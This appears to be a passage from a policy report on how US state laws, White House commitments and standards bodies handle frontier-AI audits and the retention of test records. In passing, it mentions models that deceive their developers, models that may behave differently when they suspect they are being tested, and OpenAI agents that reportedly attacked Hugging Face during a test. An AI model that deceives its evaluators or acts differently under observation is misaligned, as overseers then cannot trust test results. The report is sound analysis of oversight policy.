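NIST leaves retention periods for logs to laws and contracts. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, which leaves the job to the states. California, New York and Illinois each have such a law. California has also passed two laws on auditors, and six companies have signed a pledge at the White House. Most of these texts deal with what developers publish and who audits them, and contain few rules on which records developers must keep.

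### SB 53: publish a framework, then follow it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, shows that New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

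A large developer has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it also has to publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Our developer would put the threshold of 50 in its framework and the score of 38 in its report. A system card can serve as the report, so developers that already published cards had little new to write.

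The three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers computer intrusion only when the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. It covers expert help to people only when the help is with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could therefore argue that a study of how much its model helps human hackers falls outside these laws.

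The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. SB 53 doesn't name a particular standard or require conformity to one. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer can turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty by promising to follow it. If our developer had promised to keep raw test outputs for five years under an ISO/IEC 42001 retention schedule, deleting them after one year would break state law. Because of this risk, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

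SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents it publishes, but the law's main retention rule requires the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule covers only information the developer originally included in the document. If the 100 transcripts were never part of the transparency report, the developer can delete them at any time. A company that drafts a thorough report and redacts half of it must therefore keep more information than a company that drafts a short one.

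SB 53 does not require audits. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat; employees who report certain risks have legal protection (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that ran a test five times and reported only the lowest score might well break this rule, but the attorney general would need the other four results to prove it.

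### New York drops its rule on test records

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that came much closer to what our auditor needs. The version printed by the New York State Senate required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, including the dates of all revisions, for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The auditor could have used those dates to check whether the threshold of 50 was set before the score was known.

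The bill also required the developer to record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for the same period. If our developer had released its model in 2027 and withdrawn it in 2029, it would have had to keep the test records until 2034. The clause didn't mention weights, and a developer might have satisfied it without keeping every transcript. Still, it came closer to a general rule on test evidence than any other American text on frontier models.

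New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed both clauses when it repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The only retention rule left is the Californian one, which requires developers to keep redacted information for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

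The case for giving companies the same definitions and deadlines in every state is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the loss of the test records clause. A developer that keeps extra files for New York can still comply with California's law.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably ask for more detail about tests, but it is less clear whether it could restore the old retention rule. The department already has such rules in its cybersecurity regulation, which requires banks and insurers to keep some audit trails for three years and records of financial transactions for five.

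### Illinois orders annual audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, repeats most of the Californian duties and adds the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Section 10 contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15.

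The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report, signed by the lead auditor, describes whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the information the auditor reviewed.

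Section 10 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has a reason to ask whether the published score of 38 is right. An auditor could instead accept the score and check only that the developer published it. The Act doesn't specify which approach is enough.

Auditors get access to everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read the material on its premises. These limits help protect weights and secret test sets, but they can also leave the audit papers incomplete, because a later reviewer can't check the work of an auditor who was not allowed to keep notes.

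The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. This could mean the model that the auditors examined, but they examine a company, which may have several models. Read literally, the duty would last until five years after the company withdraws its last frontier model. The Act sets no retention period for the auditor's own papers or the test outputs.

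Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports anyway, since they exempted any it holds from freedom-of-information requests. A clearer rule in California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest.

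A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first penalty would be about the price of a moderate audit, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Deleting a record that the Illinois Act requires the developer to keep isn't among the violations that carry these penalties. New York's list of violations also omits it. In Illinois, at least, the annual auditor could report the deletion.

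Federal rules could eventually replace part of this. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent, if it includes independent audits and incident reporting. For example, if a federal regulation adopted NIST's work on testing and records, those texts could gain legal force in Illinois without another vote there.

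### California registers auditors and designates verifiers

California still doesn't require an audit, but it has started to regulate auditors. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations", or IVOs.

According to Mondaq's summary of AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029. Such an audit covers the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor lists its certifications and the laws it audits against, and submits a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO, NIST and national auditing bodies. Registration appears to rely more on disclosure than on examination, because auditors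 mostly have to describe their own credentials, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum experience for certifiers' staff.

The independence rules are stricter. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The bill treats certified public accountants in good standing as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, which may give accounting firms an advantage over small groups of AI researchers.

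AB 1405 also sets the longest retention period of any of these laws, requiring auditors to keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. An auditor who copied the 100 transcripts in 2029 to support a finding would have to keep them until at least 2039. A report must also describe the audit's limitations, so a later reader should learn whether anyone had regraded the answers.

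The ten-year retention period begins only if somebody commissions a covered audit, and no California law requires a frontier developer to commission one. An audit done for Illinois might qualify if it also assessed the controls that SB 53 requires, which it easily could because the two laws overlap so much. California would then expect the auditor to keep supporting documentation for ten years, which could be difficult because Illinois lets the developer forbid copying.

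The auditor could instead keep detailed notes and a cryptographic hash of every file it reviewed, while the developer stored the files. The hashes would let the auditor prove later which files it had seen. This works only if the developer agrees to keep the files for ten years, because nobody can regrade a transcript from its hash.

### What an IVO can do for a developer

Under SB 813, hiring an IVO is voluntary for developers, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating IVOs, drawing on existing standards from government agencies, standards bodies and auditing organisations. It must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ qualified people and remain independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO, taking into account failures to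 keep adequate documentation.

California considered writing the missing audit standard itself. In an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the enacted law, the agency must instead look for existing standards and hold working groups with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

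To avoid duplicate work, the agency should, where practicable, accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq expects this to help companies that have already paid for audits under NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, a common audit of information security. That may be optimistic, because the clause applies to a section about designating IVOs that places no audit duty on developers, and the older audit must still meet that section's requirements. If the agency accepted ISO/IEC 42001 audits widely, a developer might present a certificate for its processes to a buyer or a court that expected an assessment of its model.

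Developers have a more immediate reason to take an interest, because an audit could affect lawsuits against them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq thinks courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also hurt the developer, for example if a jury sees a report that criticised the developer's grading. Cooley, another law firm, warns that the findings of frontier AI audits in general may become evidence in litigation and show regulators where to look.

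How much protection this gives depends on which standards the agency identifies. Developers could meet an easy standard with little effort and then cite it in court, while few might choose to follow a strict one.

### The September order and its dates

On 18 September 2026, Newsom made some of the deadlines earlier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the agency to publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

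Mondaq gives two dates for the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order supports the December date, which it sets for the work under section 11549.82 of the Government Code. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* shows that AB 1405's chapter starts at section 11549.80. The May date is for SB 813. Auditors should therefore be able to register from December 2027, about a year before registration becomes compulsory.

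The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. One idea was to place IVOs inside frontier laboratories to carry out periodic audits. Another was to have somebody verify developers' frameworks and reports under "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Under that wording, the organisations that do the checking would also decide which standards are adequate.

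The agency also had to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents. Most categories in the existing definitions require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the one on models that deceive their developers excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, might not have qualified. For incidents that do qualify, the New York and Illinois laws require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the states' reporting forms also ask whether it involved internal use. Neither law requires developers to preserve the logs or weights.

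### The November report

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November 2026. Its recommendations are not law, but legislators could introduce bills based on them after returning to Sacramento on 7 December.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for AI developers. This would be a large change from SB 53, under which a developer writes the framework it must follow. Independent testing and verification would become compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

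According to CalMatters, California's standards for safety, security and transparency would refer to national and international ones. This could give SC 42 and NIST more influence over frontier developers than any existing American law does. Without suitable standards to cite, California would have to write the detailed rules on model tests itself or wait for the committees to write them.

The report also recommends that the state license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers, so that companies would no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, which tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. State assignment would remove much of that pressure, but the state would then need to know which auditors were competent to test which models.

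Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters mentions a retention period. The legislature could easily add one to a bill on mandatory verification, since an independent tester would need the developer's records anyway.

### The White House accord

The main federal text on audits is a two-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of a company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

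The structure is sensible and resembles how listed companies supervise their accounts, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. Mascellino mentions no retention period or existing audit standard, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Government officials and representatives of the companies met on 3 December 2026 and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

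The companies are thus due to hire their auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor could use that month to plan, and might even improve the standards. But the auditor will start work with criteria its clients wrote, and it is unclear whether outsiders will see the criteria or the findings.

### Auditing standards without a standard audit

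Financial auditors rely on two sets of rules. Accounting standards specify what a company should report, such as when a sale counts as revenue. Auditing standards specify how an auditor plans the work, how much evidence to collect and what to write down. In American accounting, the auditing standards are called "generally accepted auditing standards", and they apply to financial statements.

The Illinois General Assembly borrowed the phrase without defining it. Accountants have other standards for examining subjects outside the accounts, and those would fit better. They require suitable criteria, which must be measurable enough for different people to reach reasonably consistent results. Frontier AI has no equivalent of accounting standards to provide such criteria, so the developer's own framework has to serve instead, together with the short list of topics that Section 10 requires it to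 cover.

Suppose two firms audit our developer in Illinois. The first checks that the framework exists and covers every required topic, that the threshold has a date, that a manager approved the release and that the company published its score. It finds substantial compliance. The second reads the ban on false statements, asks for the transcripts and starts regrading them. Both firms could plausibly claim to have followed the law.

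The second firm still has to decide how many transcripts to regrade. If it picked 25 of the 100 at random, it would have a 58 per cent chance of including at least one of the three correct answers that the grading model marked wrong. An experienced auditor would pick only from the 62 failures, because wrongly failed answers make a model look safer than it is. Picking 25 of those raises the chance to about 79 per cent (1 − (37 × 36 × 35) / (62 × 61 × 60)). A good auditing standard would direct the auditor to the failures and suggest an acceptable chance of missing an error.

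If the firm found all three errors, it would have to decide whether they were material. The corrected score of 41 is still below the threshold of 50, so the developer could call the errors trivial. But the confidence interval would now extend slightly above 50, so the developer could no longer claim that the whole interval was below the threshold. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb for materiality, such as five per cent of profit, but there is no agreed equivalent for dangerous capabilities.

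The AI Assurance Levels are still a proposal, and ISO/IEC 42006 concerns management systems. Neither is a generally accepted way to audit a frontier model, and the laws don't require auditors to use either.

### Should the laws have waited?

The history of the borrowed phrase gives some support to legislating first. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had not inspected the stock in its warehouses, and the practice of the time didn't require them to. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to require auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, although nobody had yet written these down as a set. The accountants' institute published a tentative version in 1947, and the Commission's requirement probably helped to produce it.

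The Illinois law may have a similar effect. Few people will train as auditors unless audits are required, and the redacted reports will let auditors, developers and critics compare methods in public. The phrase "generally accepted" can also cover better methods as they appear, without an amendment. Cooley sees the law as part of a wider trend and compares it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. There too, the legislation came first, and the Commission adopted detailed rules on audit methods about a year later.

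The incidents of 2026 make delay harder to defend. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. I find this persuasive for disclosure but less so for audits, because disclosure, unlike auditing, doesn't depend on an agreed method.

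Waiting also has advantages. The first auditors will largely determine what becomes generally accepted, and if most of them only read policies, courts and buyers may accept that as a proper audit. A shallow audit could do harm, because it would reassure people and perhaps help the developer in a lawsuit. The accountants of 1941 also had an established profession to build on. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify in Illinois at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

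Software companies opposed even the registration of auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded opposition from industry associations to an earlier version of AB 1405, and Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) is a letter opposing the bill. This opposition seems unlikely to prevail. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

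A legislature or standards committee could decide what records developers must keep before it decides how to audit them, though both sides of this argument treat the two as one question. If developers had to start keeping the prompts, outputs and grades behind their release decisions in 2027, an auditor in 2030 could apply whatever methods had become accepted by then. New York had roughly this rule but repealed it before it took effect. Illinois will have audits from 2028, but developers may already have deleted the evidence auditors most want to see.

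### The American texts compared

| Text and status | Who is covered | What they must record | Minimum retention | Who checks | Standards cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California; in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | 5 years for redacted information | Attorney general; no compulsory audit | National and international standards, none by name |
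| RAISE Act, New York; from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 5 years for redacted information | Office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general; no compulsory audit | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus an annual audit report | Audit report: deployment plus 5 years. Redacted information: 5 years | Independent auditor, attorney general | Same as SB 53, plus "generally accepted auditing standards" |
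| AB 1405, California; register due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 2029 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Audit reports and supporting documentation | 10 years | Government Operations Agency | Applicable standards, including those of ISO, NIST and auditing bodies |
| SB 813, California; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Auditors that want designation as IVOs | Application, annual report on methods and independence | 5 years for redacted information | Government Operations Agency | Existing standards that the agency identifies |
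| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California; recommendations, not law | AI developers and their auditors | Wider incident reports, shutdown protocols | None mentioned in the state's announcement | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | State baselines that refer to national and international standards |
| White House accord; voluntary, first milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Six signatories | Reports to a board committee | None reported | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | None reported; the signatories are to develop their own |

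## Obstacles to writing and adopting the standards

The American laws refer to standards that mostly don't exist yet for frontier models. Committees write slowly, and developers have reasons to resist some of the requirements they might propose. A few of these obstacles have already delayed or weakened something, while others are only predicted.

### Slow committees and fast models

ISO/IEC took almost 27 months, until June 2026, to bring its logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, from registration to final draft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. In its 2026 analysis, the median time a model stayed at the top was about seven weeks, and 16 models took the lead while ISO/IEC was drafting the standard.

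Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Even if each lead had lasted three months, there would have been nine leaders in that time.

Defenders of the committees reply that requirements for a process age more slowly than thresholds for a test. Four possible provisions show how far this is true:

| Provision | What happens to it when models improve |
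|---|---|
| Every log entry has a time and identifies the component that wrote it | Nothing |
| The developer keeps the outputs behind each release decision for five years | Nothing, though the files get longer |
| The developer lists the tools that the model could use in a test | It needs new wording once agents write their own tools |
| The model solves fewer than 50 of 100 specified intrusion tasks | It is useless once the tasks leak into training data or every new model can solve them |

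The logging draft mostly supports this reply. Its basic log entry works about as well for a 2026 agent as it did for a 2024 chatbot. Its list of events that trigger logging doesn't mention tool calls, which are now very important, but a provider can log them under a broader heading.

The EU nevertheless postponed the legal duties for systems such as recruitment software by 16 months, largely because the standards weren't ready. The committees had missed a deadline in the law, and would have missed it even if no new model had appeared.

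On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, about 30 would still do so in four years. Two smaller changes might help more with AI. Companies could use a committee's interim results to support a claim of conformity, which might have let a provider rely on parts of the European logging draft before its publication. Other standards organisations could also contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

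ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, supports timely standards. But in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace the consultants who now assess draft standards. A permanent team could also save time, because a committee that gets consistent advice has less to rewrite.

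### Evaluators on the limits of their tests

Evaluators acknowledge that their tests can show little. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI. She says each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more sources of variance.

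Reuel's point affects how a committee can set a pass mark. Suppose, as before, that chance in the model's answers gives our developer's score a standard error of 2 tasks. Suppose also that the choice of tools typically shifts the score by 4 tasks, and the behaviour of other agents in the test environment by 6. If these effects are independent, the combined error is √(2² + 4² + 6²), or about 7.5 tasks. The 12-task gap between the score of 38 and the threshold of 50 is then 1.6 times the error, compared with six times when only the answers varied. For the pass mark to be meaningful, the committee would also have to specify the tools and the other agents and hold them constant.

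A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

The evaluators think their work has some value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence available about the safety of models. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

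Methods for measuring AI models are still immature, so the drafts don't set pass marks. NIST deliberately avoids prescribing methods in its outline on testing, and SC 42's testing series seems unlikely to set limits on dangerous capabilities. Rules on records don't need a pass mark, so immature measurement is a poor reason to delay them.

There is more reason to keep the outputs when tests are weak. If researchers found a reliable sign in 2029 that a model had suspected it was being tested, our auditor could search the 100 old transcripts for that sign, which she couldn't do with only the score.

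A committee has to choose which records to require before anyone knows which ones will matter. A list written in early 2024 might well have left out the reasoning that many models now write before they answer, because the first widely used models to do this appeared that September. A rule to keep everything the model wrote would have covered that reasoning.

### Who can afford to sit on a committee

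An expert who spent one day a week on the logging standard, from its registration to its final draft, would have worked on it for about 116 days. A frontier developer can easily pay for that, but a small auditing firm or university group often can't, even though these groups are the most likely to need a developer's old test outputs. Strict retention rules also benefit future auditors and the general public, who seldom send anyone to a committee.

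The Commission's proposal addresses part of this. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that national standards bodies would have to reduce the cost of participation for small and medium-sized firms. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve academia, civil society and public authorities. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three small-business groups welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation.

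It is hard to show that the membership of SC 42 or JTC 21 has weakened a particular clause. The closest evidence is that NIST loosened its documentation draft after industry groups asked for less prescriptive wording, but nobody can prove that their comments caused the change.

Developers also have knowledge that the committees need. Without their input, a committee might write a rule on training logs that requires records no training cluster can produce. The best remedy for unequal participation is probably to bring other people into the drafting early, as NIST does with its zero drafts.

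### Paying to read the rules

Most standards cost money. DIN, the German standards body, charges from €105.20 for the bilingual edition of the logging draft that CEN-CENELEC put to its members, and from €76.70 for the ISO/IEC draft on which CEN-CENELEC based it. These sums are trivial for a frontier developer but add up for a student or a small charity, because one standard often refers to several others. Some national bodies reduce this barrier by letting people read drafts free online during the comment period.

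On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse a request for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. Carl Malamud, an American activist who publishes legal texts, had made the request through his organisation. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to read the law.

CEN and CENELEC said the judgment didn't call copyright into question, while the lawyers who had helped bring the case predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews (2024). Copyright matters because the European standards organisations use sales of their standards to finance the drafting, as *Is it really all about the money* explains.

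KAN's *The end of the "paywall" for standards?* reports that only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards were harmonised in early 2026. DIN lets readers view 446 of them online for free, but downloading or printing them requires a paid licence. The managing director of DIN's publishing arm told KAN that the ruling had not yet hurt its finances, partly because the standards bodies interpret it narrowly.

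A second judgment, in April 2026, went further. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) concerns a directive that relies on ISO standards for measuring tar and nicotine. The Court held that people who want to check compliance must have free access to those standards, and that the EU must pay for that access. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) stresses that the Court again left copyright protection untouched.

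The 2024 ruling clearly covers EN 18286, since the Commission has cited it as a harmonised standard. It doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies use but the Commission has not cited. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover ISO/IEC 24970 if the Commission cited only the European logging standard, which refers to the international text. ISO and IEC are already contesting the disclosure of their standards in *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), arguing that the Commission failed to consult them or to assess the effect on international relations. The Commission's proposed regulation would require free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law. According to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, a Commission official at a hearing in March summarised the Court's position as requiring standards to be "public, free,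 and accessible".

None of this seems to have delayed an AI standard. The prediction that free access will leave the committees short of money is plausible, but they can be funded in other ways. Slovenia now uses taxes, and the British, French and Spanish standards bodies earn most of their income from services such as certification and training.

A standards body that sells certificates has a conflict of interest, because it gains from standards that companies need help to prove they have met. DIN stays out of the certification business to protect its role as a neutral moderator.

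### Rivalry between Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Governments treat standards as a way to shape markets. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's vice-president for industry, wants Europe to keep setting rules and not just follow standards designed elsewhere, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China takes part in SC 42 and hosted the committee's first plenary meeting in 2018, but it also writes its own national standards.

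If the three diverged, a developer might have to keep separate logs in three formats. There is already some evidence of divergence, since JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 existed. It did so because ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act, a problem that better relations between governments would not have removed.

Several things limit the damage. Under the Vienna Agreement, in operation since 1991, ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard in parallel. Smith describes the two logging texts as the clearest example of this in the AI Act programme. SC 42's voting rules also prevent any one country from blocking a text. Countries' rules on records are sometimes closer than their politics. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum that the AI Act sets for high-risk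 systems.

Secrecy may be a bigger problem than rivalry over drafts. EO 14409, a 2026 US executive order, creates a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to a model above the secret threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the criteria and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch an error. A classified threshold also can't go into an international standard, because every member country would have to read it. The most developed American test of intrusion ability could therefore stay out of SC 42's work.

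Other countries may try to act without the largest powers. Nearly 30 supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the station that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. He is probably right, because most frontier developers are American.

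### Trade secrets and archived weights

Developers have good reasons to keep some records private. Training logs reveal methods that were expensive to discover, and the most effective prompts from an intrusion test would help criminals. These concerns have already influenced policy. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send detailed reports to the AI Office and not to the public, and Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying documents.

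A retention rule doesn't decide who may see a record. A developer could keep every transcript for five years in a locked archive and publish none of them. Disputes over standards often confuse retention with access, and a committee could make faster progress by writing the retention clause first.

Anyone checking the records still needs access to them eventually. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. They suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise records that the auditors may not see. Relying on a summary is riskier because it can omit a crucial line, and our developer's grading model shows how easily software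 makes such mistakes.

Archived weights raise a different worry, because a thief who copies them gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards. This danger probably falls as the model ages. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.4. These scores are well within the margin of error of each other, which suggests that a thief who stole GPT-5 eight months after its release would have gained little general capability.

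This comparison is limited because a general index may hide an unusual strength in biology or hacking, old weights could still teach a competitor something about how the developer works, and open models might fall further behind. A cautious developer can reduce the risk by keeping the archive offline. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier storage estimate would fit on a single hard drive, and an auditor who arrives after three years can wait a day for someone to retrieve it. Theft from an archive is for now a predicted problem, since no case involving a retired frontier model seems to be public.

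### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

A 2025 copyright case against OpenAI illustrates the conflict between keeping and deleting records. The plaintiffs, The New York Times and other publishers, suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete their conversations. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

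OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them, but the order required it to keep them. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and many business users, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data.

OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, conflicted with privacy law and would cover an enormous number of irrelevant conversations. A district judge upheld the order in June. In October Judge Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the general duty to preserve chats. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion of chats from 26 September onwards, about four and a half months after the order began. The logs it had already saved stayed available for the case, and it had to keep preserving chats from some accounts that the publishers had identified.

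A standard that required developers to keep all user logs would meet the same objection. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased. There is an exception for records that EU or national law requires, but a voluntary standard isn't a law, so a developer could not refuse a deletion request merely because ISO/IEC 24970 recommended keeping the log. The AI Act's retention articles do have legal force, but data protection law takes precedence even over them.

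The best reply is to separate users' conversations from test evidence such as our developer's intrusion transcripts, which contain almost no personal data. For real conversations, a developer can remove names and keep a sample. The court in the New York case later took the same approach, ordering OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Investigators could learn a lot about common behaviour from a sample that large. If they searched 20 million random chats for a particular failure and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident that it occurred in fewer than about one in 6.7 million chats. But the sample probably wouldn't include the conversation of any particular person who had been harmed. A standard would need a separate rule for incidents and complaints, requiring a much smaller number of logs to be kept for longer.

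### Records as evidence in lawsuits

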